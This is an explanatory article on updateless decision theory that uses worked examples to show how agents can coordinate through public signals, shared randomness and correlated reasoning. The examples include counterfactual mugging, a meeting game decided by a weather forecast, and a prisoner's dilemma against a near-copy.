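# How updateless agents coordinate through shared randomness and common signals

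## Policies, observations and two kinds of randomness

An updateless agent is an idealised decision-maker that chooses a complete plan of action before it observes anything, then follows the plan whatever it observes. The standard agent of economics and statistics observes first, revises its probabilities, and then picks the action that looks best. The two procedures usually lead to the same behaviour. They differ when the outcome in one situation depends on what the agent would have done in another, for example when somebody predicts the agent or several copies of it exist. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, developed the idea in posts on the forum LessWrong in 2009 and 2010, and it became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Updateless agents who cannot talk to one another may still all see the same coin toss. Whether they can use it to coordinate, and what they would gain, is a question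 that involves both decision theory and game theory.

### The updateless rule

A *state*, written s, is a full description of how things might be, including what the agent will observe. The *prior* P(s) is the probability the agent gives to that state before observing anything. An *observation* is whatever information reaches the agent before it acts, and a *policy*, written π, assigns to every possible observation an action, or a probability for each action. *Utility*, U(s, π), measures how good the outcome is if the state is s and the agent follows π. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of its utilities over all states, weighted by the prior:

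EU(π) = Σₛ P(s) · U(s, π)

The updateless agent finds the policy with the highest EU(π) and follows it when an observation arrives. It ranks policies *ex ante*, using the prior, so the sum runs over every state, including those that the observation later rules out. An updating agent drops those states, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and compares actions by their expected utility under the new probabilities.

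Dropping them often makes no difference. Suppose that, in the states where the agent observes o, the outcome depends only on what the policy prescribes for o. Then the sum splits into blocks, one for each observation, and the agent can maximise each block by itself. Rescaling a block does not change which action is best in it. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Balls are drawn one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability of red, which earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the fraction of red among the balls that remain: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball. Bayesian updating gives the same numbers, although the agent has only compared policies.

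Dai asked what an AI's decision algorithm should output, given the AI's own source code and an input. He treated the possible worlds as programs that call this algorithm as a subroutine. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, his August 2009 post did not yet use the name "updateless". In February 2010, Dai's *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* made the choice of a whole policy explicit. The earlier version is now called UDT1 and the later one UDT1.1. The formula above follows UDT1.1.

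McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the later version in full. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, and every way E the world-programs might run, the agent needs a probability M(f, E) that they would run that way if it implemented f. It picks the f that maximises the sum of M(f, E) · U(E), then looks up the entry for whatever input arrives. Here the policy affects the probabilities rather than the utilities, but this only changes how the calculation is set up. It is harder to explain where M comes from. Dai called its source a "mathematical intuition" and left its workings open, so an agent can use the rule to rank policies once it knows what would follow from each, but not to find that out. The examples below stipulate M.

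### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case in which updating and updateless agents choose differently is *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer. A perfectly honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid the 100 dollars on tails. Omega never returns, and the agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails.

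| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +10,000 | −100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An updateless agent with utility equal to money pays, because the expected value of paying is 4,950 and that of refusing is 0. An agent that updates on tails ignores the payoffs on heads, so it compares −100 with 0 and keeps its money.

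Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect for this to hold. If Omega predicts either policy correctly with probability q, paying has an expected value of 5,000q − 50 and refusing has an expected value of 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better when q exceeds 0.505.

The objection to paying is that the coin has already landed, so the 10,000 dollars will never come. But an agent that refuses disagrees with its own earlier self. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, this problem affects both causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about, and evidential decision theory, which ranks them by what they are evidence for, because an agent following either would agree to the deal beforehand and refuse when the request comes. Nesov observed that an agent who knew of the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars if it refused. The updateless agent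 behaves as if it had signed, without needing the contract or the warning. Whether that makes paying *rational* is still disputed, but for coordination it matters only that paying is the better policy from the prior.

Paying is the better policy only for some priors. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who pays 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so the agent should pay only when p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Omega is the one who turned up, because it doesn't update on that observation. A defender of paying has to argue that No-mega was less likely than Omega from the start.

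*Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) points out that many problems of this kind fit a standard model from game theory, the extensive-form game. The game is a tree in which chance picks the branch at some nodes, the player picks it at others, and every endpoint has a utility. An *information set* is a group of decision nodes that the player cannot tell apart, and a policy must treat all the nodes in a set alike. In counterfactual mugging, the coin toss is the root. Tails leads to the real request, and heads leads to a node where the agent, simulated by Omega, faces what looks like the same request. The two nodes share an information set, so the agent cannot pay at one and refuse at the other. Solving the game means finding the strategy with the highest expected utility from the root, which is the updateless rule again.

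cousin_it conceded that some people object to the model giving a simulation its own decision node, and that the model's tree lacks detail if the "coin" is a mathematical fact the player could work out by a long calculation. The model cannot represent problems whose only difficulty is uncertainty about mathematics.

### Several agents with one utility function

A tree with a single player can also describe a group. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, credit this reading to a 1957 paper by Isbell, who treated the player as an organisation of many agents with the same interests. In his account, the agents act at different moments, and their instructions together make up a strategy. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, apply this reading to software.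 One program may run on many machines, and it can be useful to treat all the running instances as one agent, even though no instance has access to everything the others know.

The reading works because the members of the group have the same utility function, which makes their game a *common-payoff game*. The usual solution concept for games is *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. (In the related correlated equilibrium, players receive recommendations before choosing.) In a common-payoff game, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could do better by changing its own part, every agent would do better, so the joint policy would not have been the best. The LessWrong post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* uses this fact to argue that an agent in such a game can follow the updateless rule without assuming that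 the others are copies of itself, because they have no incentive to cheat it.

The converse fails, which weakens the argument. In an example from the discussion under that post, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms with two buttons each. If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. Otherwise they get nothing. Pressing 2 together is the best joint policy, but pressing 1 together is also an equilibrium. If Bob presses 1, Alice gets nothing by pressing 2, so she needs grounds for expecting him to follow the best joint policy. A commenter made the same correction, saying that the agent may be *justified in assuming* that the others choose as it does, but it still needs that assumption.

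Finding the best joint policy can also be hard. Tewolde and colleagues show that, when the single player may forget things, deciding whether any strategy reaches a given expected utility is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all cases in a reasonable time. Fast methods exist for a player that forgets nothing. In the theory, the updateless agent has the best policy without having to compute it.

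### Drawing once and drawing afresh

If a policy prescribes probabilities, the agent can carry it out in two ways. It can draw one complete deterministic policy at the start and follow it at every decision, which game theorists call a *mixed strategy*. If the agent has several instances, they all follow the same draw. The agent can instead make a new, independent draw at each decision, which is called a *behaviour strategy*.

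Scott Garrabrant illustrated the difference in a comment on cousin_it's post. Two identical copies of an agent, in identical situations, must each choose A or B, and they win only if they choose differently. If one random draw at the start sets the policy for both copies, they always lose, because the policy gives the same answer to the same observation. If each copy makes its own fair draw when it chooses, they win half the time. If they instead won by choosing alike, the single draw would succeed every time and the separate draws would still succeed half the time.

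This distinction makes no difference in most of game theory, because of a theorem Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. A game has *perfect recall* if its rules allow each player to remember everything it knew and chose at its earlier moves. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) states the classical result that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, one that reaches each point of the tree with the same probability.

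Memory makes the two methods interchangeable. Suppose a player moves twice and wants to go left both times or right both times, each with probability one half. If it draws once, it picks one of the two plans. If it draws afresh at each move, it can toss a coin for the first move, remember the result, and repeat that move the second time. But if it draws afresh and has forgotten the first move, no choice of probabilities for the second move will ensure that the two match.

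Copies of one agent are like the forgetful player. The copy in one room doesn't know what the copy in the other room did, so a game tree that treats both as one player lacks perfect recall, and Kuhn's equivalence fails.

Drawing a deterministic policy at random once cannot raise expected utility for a single player, or for a group equivalent to one. The expected utility of a mixed strategy is an average of the expected utilities of the deterministic policies in it, as Piccione and Rubinstein note, and an average never exceeds the largest value in it. This holds with or without perfect recall.

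Drawing afresh at each decision sometimes does better than any deterministic policy. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver must leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, but cannot tell the exits apart or remember having passed one. Home is worth 4, the first exit 0, and driving on past both exits 1. The deterministic policies yield 0 (always exit) and 1 (never exit). If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, independently, the expected payoff is 4c(1 − c) + c², which peaks at 4/3 when c = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein also reprove Isbell's result that randomizing cannot beat the best deterministic policy unless the same information set can come up more than once in a single run of the game. Copies with identical observations meet that condition. It is also met in an example from Tewolde and colleagues, where a recommendation system runs separately on many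 phones and is meant to learn what users like, but learns little if every phone shows the same content.

Garrabrant doubted that we should assume an agent can make a fresh random draw, because a deterministic program gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, and its copies cannot differ without a source of randomness outside the program. cousin_it answered that a driver can surely toss a coin. They ended up roughly agreeing that an agent that randomises is a deterministic agent with access to a coin.

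On that view a random draw is one more observation, and a deterministic policy can specify an action for each value. Copies that each read their own coin have *private randomness* and can imitate fresh draws, while copies that all read the same coin have *shared randomness* and can imitate the single draw at the start. The shared coin is most useful as a *public signal*, an observation that all the agents receive and know the others receive too. In the ideal case its arrival is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If Alice and Bob each learned the result from a private letter, and neither knew about the other's letter, Alice would have no reason to expect Bob to act on the result.

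Suppose several updateless agents receive a public signal and each acts without observing the others' choices. Their choices may still be correlated, because they may be responding to the same signal or running the same reasoning. Can agents who never update on what they observe still use the signal to coordinate? When does a shared random draw help them, given that a single draw cannot improve on the best fixed policy of a group with one utility function?

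## Can an agent act on a signal without updating on it?

An updateless agent can respond to a signal, because its policy takes the signal as an input. The agent may do one thing if the forecast is sun and another if it is rain, but it doesn't rank the policies again after hearing the forecast.

### Two friends and a forecast

Suppose two friends want to meet at either the park or the museum but cannot contact each other. Each earns 1 if they meet at the park in sun or at the museum in rain, and nothing otherwise. Sun and rain are equally likely, and both friends hear the same public forecast, which is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather. The prior therefore gives probability 0.4 to sun with a forecast of sun, 0.4 to rain with a forecast of rain, and 0.1 to each of the two cases where the forecast is wrong.

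Each friend has four deterministic policies: follow the forecast, do the reverse, always go to the park, or always go to the museum.

| One friend | The other friend | They succeed when | Value from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Follows | the forecast is right | 0.8 |
| Always park | Always park | it is sunny | 0.5 |
| Follows | Always park | it is sunny after a forecast of sun | 0.4 |
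| Reverses | Reverses | the forecast is wrong | 0.2 |
| Reverses | Always park | it is sunny after a forecast of rain | 0.1 |
| Follows | Reverses | never | 0 |

The values stay the same if "always museum" replaces "always park", and a friend who always goes to the park never meets one who always goes to the museum. The best joint policy, with a value of 0.8, is for both friends to follow the forecast. Friends who ignore the forecast can get at most 0.5.

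Friends who update on the forecast arrive at the same rule. After a forecast of sun, each raises their probability of sun from 0.5 to 0.8. If each expects the other to go to the park, going there succeeds with probability 0.8 and going to the museum always fails.

The updateless friends get the same benefit without raising the probability of sun. To decide what to do if the forecast is sun, they compare a gain of 0.4 if both go to the park with a gain of 0.1 if both go to the museum. Updating friends divide both numbers by 0.5, the probability of hearing that forecast, and compare 0.8 with 0.2. The prior already contained all the information in the forecast, as a probability for each combination of weather and forecast.

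### When updating makes a difference

The two kinds of agent can disagree when what the friends do after a rain forecast affects what they earn after a sun forecast.

A sponsor who knows both friends' policies could pay each friend a bonus b when the forecast is sun, provided that both would also have gone to the park if the forecast had been rain. Following the forecast would still be worth 0.8, because it never earns the bonus. Always going to the park would be worth 0.5 + 0.5b, which is more than 0.8 when b exceeds 0.6.

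Let b be 1, and suppose the friends hear a forecast of rain. Updating friends reason that no bonus is available today and that the museum suits the weather with probability 0.8, so they go to the museum. The sponsor knows they would do this, so they never collect the bonus, and their policy is worth 0.8. Updateless friends go to the park, probably in the rain, because a policy that sends them there is worth 1. Both pairs have heard the forecast and know what it means. The updating pair leaves days with a sunny forecast out of its calculation, just as an updating agent in counterfactual mugging leaves out the other outcome of the coin flip.

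The two pairs can still act the same way when branches are linked. If b is 0.5, always going to the park is worth only 0.75, so both pairs follow the forecast. An updateless agent can choose, from its prior, the policy of doing whatever an updating agent would do in every situation. Without the sponsor, that policy is the best one.

### Whether an updateless agent should avoid information

Some writers have said that updateless agents have a reason not to learn things. In a post for general readers, Martín Soto, who worked on updateless decision theory with the researcher Abram Demski, described such agents as scared to learn. His example was a version of counterfactual mugging in which the "coin" is the parity of the trillionth digit of pi. An agent that works out the digit before it chooses may find that it is on the losing side and see no reason to pay, but knowing the digit may be useful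 for some other purpose. Soto concluded that agents face a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the benefits of acting on the prior.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replied that he did not recognise updatelessness in this picture. He thought a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent specifically punishes it for having learned something. He described learning, for an updateless agent, as reacting to new information in the way its past self would have wanted in that branch. Such an agent can know the digit and still pay. Its updatelessness therefore protects it from being harmed by information, because knowing more doesn't make it abandon the plan.

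Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated the fear for illustration. In his restatement, the agent decides from its prior whether and how a given future action should depend on a given piece of information. More dependence allows the agent to respond better in some situations but lets other agents exploit it in others. Soto maintained that no rule settles this choice for every prior, so agents with different priors may choose conflicting policies.

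Yudkowsky's claim has a short proof in the friends' case. Any policy they could follow without a forecast is still available when they have one, since they can take the same action whichever forecast they hear. Their best policy with the forecast is therefore at least as good as their best policy without it. The argument fails in the case Yudkowsky excepted, where access to the forecast changes how somebody else treats them. For instance, the sponsor might reward only people who own no radio.

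Soto's worry is more serious for an agent that has to choose a policy before it has finished thinking. He pointed out that an agent who could foresee every use of the digit might commit to using it in a quiz and ignoring it in a mugging. But an agent usually cannot foresee every situation it will meet, and in reasoning about which policy to choose, it may discover facts it would have done better to ignore. One commenter suggested that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on observations, and accepted that they would lose some money when the coin is mathematical. Soto answered that the boundary between calculation and observation isn't sharp, and that other agents might not respect it. The friends don't have this problem, because the forecast is an ordinary observation and their prior already covers both forecasts and both kinds of weather.

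### What a signal without information changes

If a public coin toss unrelated to the weather replaced the forecast, it would still let the friends do something they could not do without it.

If two agents choose independently, the probability of a pair of actions is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(a₁, a₂) = p₁(a₁) · p₂(a₂)

This is a *product distribution*. If both agents first see a signal h, which takes each value with probability ρ(h), each can use different probabilities for each value. Their choices are independent once h is fixed, but overall they follow an average of product distributions, which is called a *mixture*:

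P(a₁, a₂) = Σₕ ρ(h) · p₁(a₁ | h) · p₂(a₂ | h)

A mixture of product distributions need not be a product distribution. Suppose two agents each choose −1 or +1, and the target is to play (−1, +1) half the time and (+1, −1) half the time. Each agent must then play −1 and +1 equally often, but independent agents who do this produce all four pairs equally often, so they cannot reach the target. With a shared fair coin, they can play (−1, +1) on heads and (+1, −1) on tails. Given enough signal values, agents can produce any distribution over joint actions, because each value can stand for one joint action and each agent can play its part in it.

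*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses this target to test agents that learn from a fixed record of joint behaviour. A central "teacher" model has access to all the information during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations and its own random input. These agents combined parts of the two valid pairs into invalid ones, even when the teacher had learned the valid pairs cleanly. When the agents also received a shared random input, their choices concentrated on the two valid pairs, although they exchanged no messages and did not see one another's actions.

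The shared input was useful to Lee and colleagues because they wanted to reproduce both recorded patterns. If two agents only wanted a high payoff, and both valid pairs earned the same reward, one could always play −1 and the other always +1, and they would collect the full reward every time without a signal. Shared input can therefore make more distributions possible without making a higher payoff possible.

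### Why shared randomness cannot raise the best value

If the agents in a group share one prior and one utility function, the larger set never contains a better policy. The proof generalises the fact that choosing one policy at random cannot beat using the best fixed policy. It allows the agents to have private observations and private randomness as well as the shared signal.

Let s be the state, which includes everything the agents observe except the signal h. Assume there are finitely many states, signal values and actions. The signal is independent of s and does not affect payoffs. A joint policy π gives each agent an action, or a probability for each action, for every combination of its own observation and the signal.

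For each signal value h, define π₍ₕ₎ as the joint policy in which all the agents act as if the signal had been h, whatever it actually is. This joint policy requires no signal. Its value is

V(π₍ₕ₎) = Σₛ P(s) · U(s, π₍ₕ₎)

where U averages over any private random draws. Because h is independent of s, the value of the original joint policy is

V(π) = Σₕ ρ(h) · V(π₍ₕ₎)

The weights ρ(h) add up to one, so V(π) is an average of the values V(π₍ₕ₎) and cannot exceed the largest of them. The group could have achieved that largest value without the signal, so no joint policy that uses the signal beats the best one that doesn't. The group can also ignore the signal, so the best attainable value is the same with or without it.

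Suppose the friends have no forecast and the probability of sun is 0.6. If both always go to the park, they succeed with probability 0.6. If they toss a fair public coin to choose between the park and the museum for both of them, they succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If each tosses a private coin, they succeed with probability 0.25. The shared coin is much better than private coins but worse than agreeing on the park. When sun and rain are equally likely, the shared coin does as well as always going to the same place.

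The proof does not apply to the forecast because the forecast is not independent of the weather. If both friends go to the park, they succeed with probability 0.8 when the forecast is sun and 0.2 when it is rain. Since the value of each action now depends on the forecast, the friends can choose the best action for each one. This policy succeeds with probability 0.8 whatever the forecast, while going to the same place regardless of the forecast succeeds with probability at most 0.5 overall.

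The proof also requires the agents to share one utility function, since otherwise the best joint policy may differ between them. They must trust a single prior. An agent that considers several priors and wants a guarantee under the worst of them may gain from choosing randomly, because a mixture can protect against outcomes that would ruin each fixed policy. No opponent or predictor may respond to the policy as a whole, because U(s, π₍ₕ₎) must depend only on what the agents do at the signal value that occurs. For example, if a sponsor paid the friends for having a policy that varies with the coin, the coin would be worth using.

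Finally, the proof assumes that one planner chose every part of the joint policy. But separate agents have to arrive at matching parts on their own, and a signal can make that harder.

### Agreeing on what the signal means

Two agents who use a signal to coordinate need the same mapping from signal values to actions. Suppose the friends only want to meet, and both places suit them equally well. If they both see the same coin flip, each has four deterministic policies instead of two: always park, always museum, park on heads and museum on tails, or museum on heads and park on tails. If each independently picks a policy at random, they pick the same one with probability 1/4 and always meet. With probability 1/4 they pick exactly opposite policies and never meet. Otherwise they meet half the time. Their overall chance of meeting is 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, the same as if each had picked a place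 at random without the coin.

The agents therefore have to coordinate on policies instead of actions. A forecast of sun makes this easy, because everyone knows that parks are for sunny days. A coin flip is harder to use, because neither heads nor tails is associated with either place.

In *Coordination via correlation*, Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) measured how much the association matters to people. They had 214 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology play 60 rounds of a game in which two players each choose X or Y. If both choose X, player 1 gets 9 points and player 2 gets 3. If both choose Y, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 9. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The players disagree about which match is better, so this isn't a common-payoff game, but both prefer either match to a mismatch.

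Without a signal, the game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses its preferred action with probability 3/4. The players then match only 37.5% of the time and expect 2.25 points each. If both follow a public signal that is equally likely to be X or Y, they always match and expect 6 points each.

Before each round, some subjects saw a computer announcement of X or Y, others saw @ or #, and a control group saw no announcement. The instructions explained the probabilities and stated that both players received the same announcement, but avoided the word "recommendation" and gave no hint that the announcement might be useful. In each condition, some subjects played each round with a partner chosen at random from a group of six, and others kept one partner throughout. The revelation principle implies that X and Y should work no better than @ and #, so long as all players use the symbols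 in the same way.

| Partners | Announcement | Matched, all 60 rounds | Matched, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | X or Y | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Random | @ or # | 58.0% | 67.4% |
| Random | None | 54.8% | 59.6% |
| Fixed | X or Y | 85.7% | 87.8% |
| Fixed | @ or # | 91.5% | 100% |
| Fixed | None | 86.9% | 80.0% |

With random partners, announcements of X and Y worked far better than @ and #, which did not improve significantly on having no announcement. All nine groups who saw X or Y took the letters literally. Among the nine groups who saw @ or #, Duffy and colleagues could identify a common mapping in only five, three of which linked @ with X and two with Y. Their standard for a common mapping was loose, since it relied on the most frequent kind of match for each symbol in the last ten rounds. Only one of the nine groups matched every time in those rounds. In one group with no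 common mapping, play was close to the equilibrium without a signal, with player 1 choosing X 76.7% of the time and player 2 choosing it 25.6% of the time.

Fixed partners did well under all three conditions, with no statistically significant differences between the conditions. Many pairs took turns, choosing X together in one round and Y together in the next. Two of the eight pairs who saw @ or # ignored the symbols almost completely and still matched in at least 95% of rounds. Unlike randomly matched strangers, fixed partners have a shared history, so both can condition on what they did in the previous round.

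People are not idealised updateless agents, and these subjects had 60 rounds to learn. An updateless agent that plays once cannot find a mapping by trial and error. If it plays repeatedly, its policy can include a rule for learning one, but the agents' rules must be compatible. The experiment still bears on the step that the proof leaves out. Its subjects knew the payoffs and probabilities, and knew that the other player saw the same symbol. With random partners, most of the groups who saw @ or # still failed to coordinate reliably. To get the 6 points available in theory, an agent needs a prior with some information about how others will interpret the signal.

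### Public signals that agents understand differently

Agents may agree on a rule and still disagree about which signal they have received. *Coordination through ambiguous language* (Crescenzi, 2022) gives the example of a central banker who announces that interest rates will stay constant if economic growth is "sustained". Every firm hears the announcement, but each may have its own threshold for sustained growth and may not know the others' thresholds.

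A smaller example shows what happens to the firms' beliefs. Ann and Bob both use the word "extreme" for very low and very high temperatures, but with different limits. There are four equally likely temperatures. Both call the first extreme, only Ann calls the second extreme, only Bob the third, and neither the fourth. Each learns only whether the temperature is extreme by their own definition.

At the first temperature, Ann and Bob both believe that the temperature is extreme. But Ann knows only that it is the first or the second, and Bob would call just one of those extreme, so she gives probability 1/2 to his sharing her belief. Bob is equally unsure whether she shares his. Their shared belief therefore falls short of the common knowledge that a public signal ideally creates.

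If Ann and Bob adopted the rule "museum if it is extreme, otherwise park", they would meet at the first and fourth temperatures but not at the second and third. That is half the time, no better than tossing separate coins, even though they had agreed on the rule word for word. They would do better to ignore the temperature and always go to the museum.

In another of Crescenzi's examples, the players, unlike Ann and Bob, don't know that they may understand the signal differently. Two players each earn 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't, and there are two equally likely states. Player 1 reads a different signal in each state and switches actions accordingly, while Player 2 reads the same signal in both states and never switches. Each believes that the other always reads the signal as it does, so each expects to match every time, but they match in only one of the two states. Neither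 has a reason to change its behaviour, because each is doing the best it can given its own understanding of the signal.

An updateless agent can allow for ambiguity if its prior contains the right probabilities. Suppose the friends who follow the weather forecast understand it the same way with probability r and in opposite ways otherwise, independently of whether the forecast is right. Following it is then worth 0.8r, because they go to different places whenever they understand it differently. Both going to one fixed place is worth 0.5, so they should follow the forecast only if r is greater than 0.625. Below that, they do better to pick one place and ignore the forecast. But because sun and rain are equally likely, the park and the museum are equally good, and each friend still needs a reason to expect the other to pick the same one.

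## Correlated choices when no one can see the others choose

Two friends who like the park and the museum equally may be able to meet without a signal if they think alike, because each can treat their own choice as evidence about the other's. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should act on such evidence, and the disagreement affects updateless agents too.

### Four conditions that usually come together

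In a simultaneous-move game, players choose without seeing each other's choices. "No-peeking" is a descriptive label for this arrangement, not an established term. Game theorists usually make three more assumptions along with it, so that four conditions hold at once:

- No player observes another's act before choosing.
- No player's act has a causal influence on another's.
- No player predicts another's act by working through its reasoning.
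- The acts are probabilistically independent. Learning one player's act a would not change the probability of another's act b, so P(b | a) = P(b).

Theorists who read a Nash equilibrium as a set of beliefs usually infer evidential independence from causal independence, as Spohn and Radzvilas describe in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*. Because the players cannot affect each other's choices, these theorists conclude that each player treats any one player's choice as no evidence about another's.

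Players who can't see each other choose may still make correlated choices if those choices have a common cause. *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?* (Brandenburger 2007) quotes an example that the game theorist Robert Aumann gave in 1987. Two players went to the same business school, and a third player knows this but doesn't know what the school teaches. The third player should expect the other two to act alike but can't guess how they will act. The two graduates need not have colluded or even met.

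Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, also involves prediction. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor acted before the agent chose, so it could not see the choice, and the choice cannot change what is in the box. But the contents and the choice are still correlated, because the predictor worked out how the agent would reason.

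| Situation | Observation | Causal influence | Prediction | Dependent acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers who toss separate coins | No | No | No | No |
| Graduates of the same school | No | No | No | Yes |
| An agent and Newcomb's predictor | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent and a predictor who fills the box regardless | No | No | Yes | No |

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden distinguishes similarity from prediction as reasons to cooperate. Alice may cooperate because Bob is similar to her, so her cooperating makes him more likely to cooperate too. Or she may cooperate because Bob is predicting her and will respond to what he predicts. To study similarity alone, Finnveden assumes that Bob observes nothing that correlates with Alice's act, apart from his own choice and its effects.

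### Whether every correlation comes from a signal

Brandenburger asked whether signals can explain all coordinated play. Ann's and Bob's acts may be correlated only because both saw the same coin toss, though an observer who expects the correlation may think they chose jointly.

More generally, Ann receives a signal ω₁ and Bob receives a signal ω₂. Brandenburger requires that, given the signals, each player's act depends only on that player's own signal:

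P(a, b | ω₁, ω₂) = P(a | ω₁) · P(b | ω₂)

When no player can see the others choose, independent signals always produce independent acts, so any dependence between the acts must come from the signals. If the players have no other information, a shared signal with enough values can produce any pattern of dependence between their acts.

Signals can fail to explain play when the players also have private information. Suppose Ann chooses between up and down, and Bob between left and right. Each first tosses a private coin, all four results are possible, and the observer has these beliefs:

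| Ann's coin | Bob's coin | What the observer believes |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | They never play (up, left) |
| Tails | Heads | They never play (up, right) |
| Heads | Tails | They never play (down, left) |
| Tails | Tails | They sometimes play (up, left) |

Assume the signals are independent of the coins and each player responds only to its own coin and signal. Take any pair of signals. The players never play (up, left) on two heads, so either Ann never goes up on heads or Bob never goes left on heads. If Ann never goes up on heads, she always goes down, so Bob can never go left on tails. If Bob never goes left on heads, he always goes right, so Ann can never go up on tails. In both cases they cannot play (up, left) on two tails, which contradicts the last row.

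Brandenburger adapted this proof from a version of Bell's theorem in quantum mechanics. He concluded that players sometimes coordinate in a way that cannot be reduced to separate choices based on signals. He suggested that Ann and Bob might talk after tossing their coins, or base their choices on measurements of entangled particles. He allowed that someone with a strict view of non-cooperative games could instead rule out the observer's beliefs.

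Agents who cannot talk and have no quantum equipment face the same limit even if they are copies. Two copies of a program each receive a coin toss and return an act. If the tosses don't affect which program the copies run, the program satisfies the conditions that Brandenburger placed on signals. An outside observer can therefore describe shared reasoning as a hidden signal. For the agents themselves, shared reasoning differs from a public signal because they can read the signal before they choose, but they learn the result of their reasoning only by choosing.

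### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Suppose the other player is a near-copy of the agent, sitting in a separate room and reasoning in much the same way. Let r be the probability that the near-copy acts as the agent does, whichever act the agent chooses. An evidential agent uses this probability to evaluate each act:

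Value of cooperating = 3r

Value of defecting = 1·r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Cooperating is better when 3r > 5 − 4r, which means r > 5/7, or about 0.714.

| r | Cooperate | Defect | Evidential agent | Causal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | Defects | Defects |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | Defects | Defects |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Cooperates | Defects |

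The two middle columns give the evidential values. A causal agent treats the near-copy's act as fixed, because nothing the agent does can affect it. If the near-copy cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q for every q, so the causal agent defects at every r.

At r = 1, the causal agent compares outcomes that cannot occur, because both players always make the same choice. Its defenders answer that the near-copy's act is already settled, or at least beyond the agent's influence, and that defecting gives a higher payoff in either case. The evidential agent replies that it will get 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and that it knows this before choosing.

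Resemblance alone does not make the evidential agent cooperate. Suppose the near-copy cooperates with probability 0.9 if the agent cooperates and 0.5 if the agent defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2.7 and defecting has 3, so the evidential agent defects, even though the near-copy would very likely cooperate if the agent did. The agent's choice depends on how much the probability of the other's act changes with its own. Finnveden calls this change the agent's perceived acausal influence on the other.

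Such influence can be one-way. In one of Finnveden's cases, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks that her choice changes the probability of Bob's corresponding choice by 0.5 but doesn't change the probability of Carol's. Bob has the same belief about his influence on Carol, and Carol has it about hers on Alice. Alice sending money to Bob would be evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which doesn't help Alice. Alice sending money to Carol would be evidence that Bob will send money to Alice, so her expected gain from sending money to Carol is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Each evidential agent therefore helps the person who thinks they can influence it.

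An updateless agent compares policies. It has no observation to respond to here, so its deterministic policies are to cooperate and to defect. If its prior assigns probability r to the near-copy's policy matching its own, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 5 − 4r, and the agent makes the same choice as the evidential agent. If it instead holds the near-copy's policy fixed, it defects.

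Choosing from the prior therefore doesn't settle the dispute between causal and evidential theory. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) make a similar point about a Newcomb predictor who relies on the agent's genes. A commitment made at any time after the agent's birth has no effect on the prediction, so a causal agent would commit to taking both boxes, while an evidential agent would commit to taking only the opaque one. The paper uses the evidential version of ex ante value, which conditions on the policy.

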